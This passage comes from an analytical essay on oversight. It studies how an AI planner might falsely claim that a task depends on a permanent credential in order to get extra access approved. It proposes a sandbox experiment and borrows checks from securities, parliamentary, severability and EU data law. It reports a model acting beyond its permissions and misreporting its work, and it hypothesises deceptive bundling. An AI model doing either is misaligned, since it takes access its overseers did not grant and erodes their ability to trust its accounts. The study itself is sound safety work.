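Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model could carry on with a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools or services when that was unsafe. It had also improved at avoiding "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is finished. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that it is hard to keep an agent within its permissions while still letting it push through obstacles. An agent that has learned to get past obstacles may treat the approver's refusal of F as another obstacle.

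According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI will keep the same base model for later versions and train it with rewards for the correct behaviour. The press reports give no failure rates, so outsiders cannot judge how large the problem was. The model's inaccurate reports are as relevant as the scope problem, because an approver who refuses F often has only the agent's own account of whether it left F out.

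### What the evidence on agents leaves out

An agent that deletes an extra file has exceeded its authority, but it hasn't bundled anything, because it never asked anyone to approve a package.

| Evidence | Was there an unwanted item? | Was it packaged with a wanted one? | Did someone approve the package? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mergers | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Mixed pull requests | Unknown | Sometimes, if there was one | Yes |
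| Out-of-scope benchmark | Yes | No, the agent just acted | No |
| Locked file in the audits | Yes | Yes, as part of the edit | No |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Yes | Not reported | No, it acted without asking |

AI agents do extra work, and they sometimes present extra access as part of a necessary job, but the results don't show that they do either to get something approved. No published experiment appears to have tested whether an AI planner ties unwanted items to wanted ones when the approver can refuse individual parts of the plan.

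### An experiment that would test it

A direct test would give a planner the same task under two rules, take-it-or-leave-it approval and partial approval, and tell it which rule applies. Everything else would stay the same, as in Qu and colleagues' paired scenarios. A short program with fixed values for each component could act as the approver.

Each task would run in a sandbox, a closed copy of a real system, and would be solvable without extras. It would also offer the planner two optional items. One, like F, would make the planner's later tasks easier, and the other, like G, would not benefit the planner.

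The researchers would then count the stated dependencies that prove unnecessary. For each one, they would ask a different planner to do the rest of the job without the item the plan claims to need, then run the result. If it passes the same tests at about the same cost, the dependency was unnecessary. The planner will sometimes miss an alternative that exists, so the count would be a minimum.

Deleting an item from a plan wouldn't be enough to show whether the item is needed. *From Plan to Action* (2026) reports an experiment that removed one phase from the plans that coding agents follow. GPT-5 mini did much worse without the phase in which it checks its own work, which suggests that it needs that phase. But agents did worse with an incomplete plan than with no plan, so some failures after a deletion come from the broken plan and not from the missing step. With a shortened plan, some agents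 also fixed problems that they had failed to fix before.

Comparing the two rules would help distinguish carelessness from strategy. A planner that wants F gains from falsely claiming that the main task depends on it when the approver can refuse F separately, but has no reason to do so when she must take the whole plan anyway. The hypothetical figures below show the share of plans that would falsely tie each item to the main task.

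| Kind of planner | F, whole plan only | F, parts refusable | G, whole plan only | G, parts refusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuses old methods without checking | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| States more dependencies whenever they matter | 10% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Protects what is useful to it | 10% | 20% | 10% | 10% |

The second row shows why the test needs G. A planner might list more dependencies under partial approval just because dependencies matter more there, and that would affect both items. Only the third row suggests bundling. With these figures, and assuming the plans are independent, the researchers would need about 340 plans under each rule for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between F and G.

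Counting stated dependencies would miss a planner that hid the credential inside the data copy, or one that left out the temporary credential. To catch these cases, the researchers could compare the access requested in each plan with the access the clean solution uses. They could also measure what the approver loses. In the database move, she loses 5 points because of the false dependency of C on F, but she would lose nothing if the false dependency were on something she wanted anyway.

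The planner shouldn't be able to tell that it is in a test. Continuing real sessions, as Lim and Neo did, would help, and a plan request could come at the end of a real session in the same way. Lim and Neo asked a judge to compare transcripts with real ones and pick the more realistic. Their continued sessions won 42% of the time, nearly the same as the 43% for the real sessions they came from. Scenarios that a model invented from scratch won only 29%.

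The experiment would be most informative if researchers ran it on the same model before and after training it on rewards that depend on approval. The previous section argued that such training could teach a planner to bundle without any intention to deceive. If it does, false ties to F should increase after training when the approver can refuse parts, but false ties to G should not.

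## What can keep a planner from inventing dependencies?

Companies, parliaments, courts and public buyers have all had to decide whether a proposer may put two items into one package. They rarely try to prove that the proposer meant to deceive anyone. Their tests are therefore useful to an approver who doubts that the data copy (C) needs the permanent credential (F), because she usually can't tell whether a planner is being deceptive or careless.

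### A separate vote on each matter

Since 1992, US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules have required public companies' voting forms to give shareholders a separate choice on "each separate matter". According to the text on FindLaw, this applies "whether or not related to or conditioned on the approval of other matters". A company therefore can't avoid separate votes by stating that one item depends on another.

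The rules don't define a separate matter, so courts have had to decide what counts as one. In early 2013 Apple asked its shareholders for a single vote on four changes to its charter. One would have required shareholder approval before the board could issue preferred stock, which carries special rights. The others would have made it easier to elect directors by majority vote, given the shares a tiny nominal value to reduce state fees, and removed obsolete text. The hedge fund Greenlight Capital supported at least two of the changes, but it had been urging Apple to issue preferred stock and wanted the board to stay free to do so without a shareholder vote. Apple refused to split the proposal, and Greenlight sued.

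In *Greenlight Capital, L.P. v. Apple, Inc.* (2013), Judge Sullivan blocked a shareholder vote five days before the meeting. He found it likely that Apple had bundled separate matters, and he rejected five defences that a planner could easily adapt.

| Apple's defence | The judge's answer | A planner's version |
|---|---|---|
| All four changes amend one document | That would excuse all but the most extreme packages | "It's all one migration" |
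| Other companies do the same | No court had found those packages lawful | "Migrations normally use an administrator account" |
| The SEC saw the proposal and didn't object | Silence isn't approval | "Nobody objected last time" |
| The other changes are technical | Apple also said that delaying one of them would be a serious burden | "The credential is a detail of the copy" |
| Every change is good for shareholders | Shareholders decide what is good for them | "The credential will save you time" |

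In its fourth defence, Apple called the nominal value too minor for its own vote, but also argued that the company and its shareholders would suffer if they had to wait for it. An approver can look for the same contradiction when a planner calls F a detail and then predicts serious trouble without it.

Apple's sincerity did not change the result. Sullivan wrote that the rules cover more than deliberate coercion, because a package also prevents shareholders from telling the board what they think of each item.

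Management must separate the items, but a shareholder who thinks it has failed to do so must go to court. To stop a vote, she has to show that she would probably win. The SEC has said it relies on such lawsuits because it has few staff. Greenlight owned 1.3 million shares and could afford to sue, but most shareholders can't justify the expense, which may partly explain why bundled proposals remain common.

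Staff guidance in the SEC's *Exchange Act Rule 14a-4(a)(3)* (2014) makes an exception to the rules, allowing a single vote on items that are "inextricably intertwined". In its example, a company lowers the dividend on a series of preferred stock and extends the stock's maturity date in return. Each change is the only thing given in exchange for the other. The staff would not treat items as intertwined merely because the company negotiated them with someone else, or because one side considers one of them essential to the deal. By that standard, a planner's statement that F is "essential to the migration" would not by itself justify a single approval.

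The same guidance lets a company attach any number of immaterial changes to one material change, unless it has reason to think shareholders want a separate say on them. The SEC staff's examples include changes to the nominal value of shares, though Sullivan had doubted that this was merely technical. He had also doubted that technical items could accompany an important one at all, since they might still sway the vote. Companies may even combine several important changes to an employee share plan. Cox and colleagues argue that the staff's interpretations have weakened the rules and have no basis in the SEC's original explanation or in the court decisions.

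Elections of directors leave less to interpret. Cox and colleagues note that the form must let shareholders withhold their vote from any individual candidate, so nobody has to argue about whether two candidates are separate matters. An approver could also decide in advance that some items always get their own line, such as permanent access, deletions and spending above a set amount. F would then need its own approval, whatever the planner called it.

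### Dividing a motion and cutting a law

In the US House of Representatives, a single member can demand separate votes on parts of a motion. Rule XVI allows this if the parts are "so distinct in substance that, one being taken away, a substantive proposition remains". The presiding officer decides this by reading the text, and the member doesn't have to show that anyone dislikes either part.

If the approver takes F out of the original plan, "move the customers to the new server" is still a complete proposal. But a test of the text depends on the drafter's wording. If the planner writes C as "copy the data with the credential from F", taking F out leaves C referring to a step that is no longer in the plan. The House majority can also avoid the rule more directly by adopting terms of debate that forbid division, and no member may divide the resolution that sets those terms. A planner that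 could change its own approval settings could likewise prevent the approver from dividing its plan.

Courts face a related question when they find part of a law unconstitutional and must decide whether to keep the rest. In *Alaska Airlines v. Brock* (1987), the US Supreme Court considered a 1978 law that required airlines to give hiring preference to workers who lost their jobs because of deregulation. The law also let one house of Congress block the regulations for this programme, which the Constitution doesn't allow. The airlines argued that the whole hiring programme was therefore invalid.

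The Court kept the programme and dropped the veto. Under its test, the rest of a law survives if it can operate by itself, unless it is evident that Congress wouldn't have passed it without the invalid part. The hiring duty needed few regulations, and Congress had shown little interest in the veto. Whoever wants the whole law to fail must show that its parts can't be separated, and needs strong evidence if the law has a clause saying they can. Without such a clause, the Court doesn't presume that the parts belong together.

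Some laws contain the opposite clause, under which the remaining parts are void if a court strikes one down. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), Justice Kavanaugh wrote that courts should follow either kind of clause except in extraordinary circumstances, though that part of his opinion didn't have a majority. It makes sense for courts to follow a legislature's clause, because the legislature could have refused to pass the remaining parts. A planner has no authority to refuse the move on the approver's behalf. If it writes that C and F are inseparable, she can treat that as a claim and ask for evidence.

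Another weakness of applying the severability test to plans is that it depends on what the author would have wanted, and a plan's author is the planner. A planner trying to get F approved could say it would never have proposed the move without F. The approver's wishes should decide instead, as shareholders' wishes do under the SEC rules. She can say what she wants, whereas judges must guess what a past Congress would have done.

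### Contracts in lots and consent to data use

The European Union's 2014 directive on public procurement requires public buyers either to divide a contract into lots, so that smaller firms can compete, or to give their main reasons for not doing so. Good reasons listed in the directive's preamble include excessive technical difficulty and the risk that coordinating several contractors would endanger the work.

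The buyer's duty to explain is light. The preamble lets the buyer rely on any reason it considers relevant, without supervision by authorities or courts, although member states may impose stricter rules. A stock sentence about coordination could therefore be enough, and a planner under the same duty could write "one credential keeps the migration simple" for every job.

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is stricter. Consent to the use of personal data must be freely given, and the company must be able to show that it was. The law's preamble presumes that consent isn't free if a company won't provide a service without consent to data use that the service doesn't need. The same applies if people can't consent separately to different uses when that would be appropriate.

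Meta tried to avoid the need for consent by describing personalised advertising as part of its contract with Facebook and Instagram users. The Irish regulator rejected this and fined the company €390 million in January 2023. That July, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company relying on a contract must show that the data use is objectively indispensable to the contract's main purpose. Meta then let European users refuse consent if they paid for a subscription, which it priced from €9.99 a month. The European Commission fined it €200 million in April 2025 under a separate law on large digital platforms.

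### Does the rest work, and does anyone want it?

These tests have different purposes, but they depend on whether the rest works without the item and whether anyone would want the rest without it.

| Rule | When the rest can stand alone | Whose wishes matter | Who has to justify what |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC separate votes | The items aren't inextricably intertwined | Shareholders | Management must separate the items, but a shareholder must sue |
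| House division | A substantive proposition remains | Any member who demands it | Nobody, since the presiding officer reads the text |
| Severability | The remaining law can operate | The legislature that passed it | The side that wants the whole law to fail |
| EU lots | Dividing the contract isn't too difficult or risky | The buyer | The buyer, who only has to state a reason |
| GDPR consent | The service doesn't need the data | The user | The company |

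The approver needs to ask both questions. If she checked only whether the move still ran without each part, she would reject the backup (A) along with the credential (F). She wants to keep the backup and drop the credential, and only the second question separates them.

### Making the planner give a reason

The approver can treat components as independent unless the planner states what would fail without the dependency. If the planner writes only "C depends on F", the approver would send it back, and the planner would have to give a reason or rewrite C so that it runs without F.

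The software shouldn't delete the unexplained tie and run the rest, because a careless planner may have forgotten to explain a real one. Suppose rejecting the backup gains the approver 1 point, but the copy has a 2% chance of destroying records, a loss she values at −500. Rejecting the backup then loses her 10 points on average, twice what F would lose her. The default should therefore determine who has to explain the tie, and the agent should wait until someone has explained it.

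A reason is useful only if she can check it. Here are three that the planner might give for C's need for F.

| Stated reason | What she learns |
|---|---|
| "The credential is essential to the migration" | The planner considers F important |
| "The copy logs in with the credential that F creates" | The planner chose a method that uses F |
| "The copy takes 20 hours and temporary credentials last 12" | A fact she can check, and a reason to ask about renewal |

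Only the last one describes a limit outside the plan. The planner also has to expect that somebody will check its reasons. Otherwise it can supply a stock sentence, as the EU directive lets a public buyer do.

### Running the move without the credential

To test whether C needs F, someone can copy the system into a closed environment, block permanent accounts, and run the move with temporary access. If customers can use the new server at the end, the move doesn't need F. Each stated dependency takes one run to test, so the move's five stated dependencies, including the false one, take five runs instead of one for each of the 128 possible combinations of steps.

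The test can wrongly confirm a dependency if the plan's copy uses F to log in and the tester only deletes F. The tester also has to supply another way to log in, just as RucTangle has to find the right group of code changes before the project runs.

The test can also make a real dependency look unnecessary. A small test database might copy in ten minutes, well before a 12-hour credential expires. One temporary credential would then seem to be enough, but the real copy would stop after 12 hours unless the agent renewed it. A successful test copy also never uses the backup, so A would look unnecessary. The tester would have to interrupt the copy and check whether the company could recover its records. A test environment also has no real customers placing orders, and it may not have the company's actual network limits.

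A dependency that the planner has built into the design can pass even a careful test. Suppose the planner chooses a copying program that accepts only permanent administrator accounts. A temporary credential will then fail, and anyone who tests only the finished plan will conclude that the copy needs F. Meta's argument about advertising was similar, since the advertising was necessary only if one accepted Meta's description of the service. To find this kind of dependency, somebody has to start again from what the approver wants.

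### Asking a second planner

The approver can give another planner the goal and one limit, that the plan may not create a permanent credential. She shouldn't show it the first plan, because it might reuse the same copying program. Stating the limit works better than just asking for a second plan, since a planner without the limit could include F by default.

A clean version that passes the test is much stronger evidence against the dependency than a failed attempt is for it. Asking more planners helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose a clean method exists and each planner misses it one time in five. The last column assumes that half of those misses come from a fault all the planners share.

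| Planners asked | Chance that all miss it, with unrelated mistakes | Chance that all miss it, with a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10% |

If the planners share a fault, the third one adds almost nothing, so a model from another developer, or an engineer who has done such a move before, would be a better second opinion than another copy of the same model.

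### Asking what removal would cost

The planner could also be required to state, for each item it ties to another, how much money, time or risk removing that item would add. For F, the true answer is one renewal during the copy, which the approver values at −1. She would accept that, since removing F saves her 5.

A planner can try to keep F by exaggerating how much she would lose by removing it. If it claims she would lose 4, she still removes F, because 8 − 4 = 4 is better than the 3 she gets by keeping it. She keeps F only if the claimed loss is above 5, so the planner has to exaggerate more than fivefold, and a claim that large is easier to disprove than a small one. If the planner says that F can't be removed, she can treat that as an unlimited loss and ask for the test results.

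Two rules would limit inflated prices. The planner would have to do the job at its stated price if she accepted, and she could ask a second planner for a price. If the second planner offers the clean move for a loss of 1, she can ignore the first planner's 6. These rules work for money and hours but not very well for risk. A planner might claim that temporary credentials make a failed copy more likely, and one successful copy wouldn't disprove this.

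### Having someone else draw the dependencies

A planner that draws its own dependency graph is checking its own claims. Another model, a person or ordinary software could draw the graph from the goal and the tools' documentation. They would find that copying needs read access to one server and write access to the other for about 20 hours, and that nothing needs access after the job. If they worked from the planner's text instead, they might repeat its arrow from C to F.

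Some recent results support using a separate checker. Hao and colleagues compared four ways of checking a plan and then revising it once. They tested each on all twelve combinations of three planning methods and four sets of 500 tasks. A plan counted as correct only if its steps and dependencies exactly matched a reference plan. The table averages the twelve combinations for GPT-4o, the main model in the study.

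| Check before the revision | Plans fully correct | Combinations that improved | Combinations that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check or revision | 47.2% | – | – |
| The model revises its own plan without other feedback | 39.1% | 0 | 12 |
| A language model compares the steps with the request | 38.2% | 3 | 9 |
| Software checks each dependency against a list of valid ones | 48.5% | 6 | 0 |
| A network trained on plan graphs scores the steps and dependencies | 56.2% | 12 | 0 |

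When GPT-4o revised its own plans, the results got worse every time. In the worst case, on tasks such as shopping and web search, the share of correct plans fell from 78.8% to 43.1%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may review their own work better, but this result is a good reason not to assume that self-revision can only help.

Hao and colleagues kept a revised plan only if the trained network scored it higher than the original, a safeguard the self-review lacked. A badly designed checker can still do harm. When they replaced the network with a simpler one that ignored how the steps connect, one combination fell from 41.2% correct to 33.0%, below the result with no check.

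These experiments measured ordinary mistakes, and the planners had nothing to gain from an extra step. The experiments also used a reference plan for comparison, which an approver doesn't have. The software that checked dependencies against a list did no damage, but it would accept the tie between C and F. Hao and colleagues found that some dependencies on the list didn't fit the user's request. So the results favour a separate checker, but nobody has shown that one can catch a planner inventing a dependency to get something approved.

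### Holding false dependencies against the planner

Some false dependencies become apparent only after the job. If the access log shows that the agent used F only during the copy, temporary access would have been enough. The company can record the planner's false claim of need and what the approver lost because of it. The company could then require a planner with a bad record to supply a test run with every dependency it states.

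How much this deters a planner depends on how often someone checks. Suppose F is worth f to the planner, and a check catches the false dependency with probability q. If caught, the planner loses F and receives a penalty P. Its average gain from inventing the dependency is (1 − q)f − qP, which is negative when P is greater than f(1 − q)/q. If the company catches half of the false dependencies, the penalty must be greater than f. If it catches one in five, the penalty must be greater than 4f.

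A short record is weak evidence of how often a planner invents dependencies. Three false dependencies out of ten are about five times as likely from a planner that gets 30% wrong as from one that gets 10% wrong. One out of ten is about three times as likely from the planner that gets 10% wrong. The company would need to check dozens of dependencies before it could confidently tell whether a planner was bad or had just been unlucky.

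If developers use the record in training, a planner that loses reward for each false dependency it states could learn to avoid the penalty by putting the credential inside C. It might also stop stating real dependencies, including C's need for the backup. The record should therefore count missing dependencies too, and compare the access each plan requested with the access the job used.

### Ties that the planner declares openly

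Some packages are legitimate even though their parts would work separately. A hosting company might rent the new server only on a one-year contract, although the move needs it for just a month, until the customer's own replacement arrives. The planner can't remove that condition, but it should say that the hosting company set it and not claim that the copy needs a year.

Kahan and Rock, in *Explicit and Implicit Bundling in Shareholder Voting on Cleansing Acts* (2025), argue for open conditions of this kind in company mergers. Since 2015, courts in Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, have usually treated an informed, uncoerced shareholder vote for a merger as also clearing the directors of claims that they mishandled the sale. A shareholder who wants the merger must therefore forgive the directors too.

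In one of Kahan and Rock's examples, a company is worth $1 billion and a buyer would pay up to $1.2 billion. The board arranges for shareholders to receive $1.15 billion and managers $50 million. Shareholders will probably vote yes because they gain $150 million, but their vote doesn't show that they consider the payment to managers fair. The approver who accepts F to get a plan worth 3 is in the same position.

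Kahan and Rock would prefer two independent votes, one on the merger and one on forgiving the directors. If the board wants the merger to depend on forgiveness, they would have the board say so and still hold both votes. A shareholder who wants the merger would still be under pressure to vote for both, but stating the condition openly has three advantages. The board must say exactly what it wants forgiven. A court can judge whether the condition is coercive, which it can't easily do when the law itself ties the two together. And shareholders can vote for the merger and against forgiveness, so a result of 80% for the merger and 60% for forgiveness would embarrass the directors even though both passed.

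The planner could likewise put the move and F on separate lines and write "offered only together" beside them. The approver could mark yes on the move and no on F, and still go ahead if she had no better choice. Her refusal would stay in the record, so nobody could later count F as a credential she wanted, and her manager could decide whether the planner should be allowed to set such a condition. She would still end up with 3 instead of 7, but she would know that the planner chose to tie the two together and that another planner might not require it.

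Similarly, the SEC's *Exchange Act Rule 14a-4(a)(3)* guidance on mergers lets companies make a deal depend on separate votes if the voting form clearly discloses the condition.

But only some parties should be able to set conditions. Kahan and Rock would generally let an outside buyer demand forgiveness for its conduct, because the buyer is free to walk away. They would not let directors make a good merger depend on shareholders forgiving them, because directors have a duty to offer shareholders a good merger anyway. By the same reasoning, the hosting company may insist on a one-year contract, but a planner that works for the approver should not be able to hold back the move until it gets a credential for itself.

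Kahan and Rock also expect directors to try to get around this by having the buyer demand forgiveness on their behalf, and would therefore usually refuse such demands unless the buyer would otherwise have to cover the directors' liability. A planner could do the same by choosing a supplier or a copying program that requires permanent administrator rights and then presenting the requirement as somebody else's. The approver should ask to see the requirement in the supplier's own documents, and ask the second planner whether another supplier would do the job without it.
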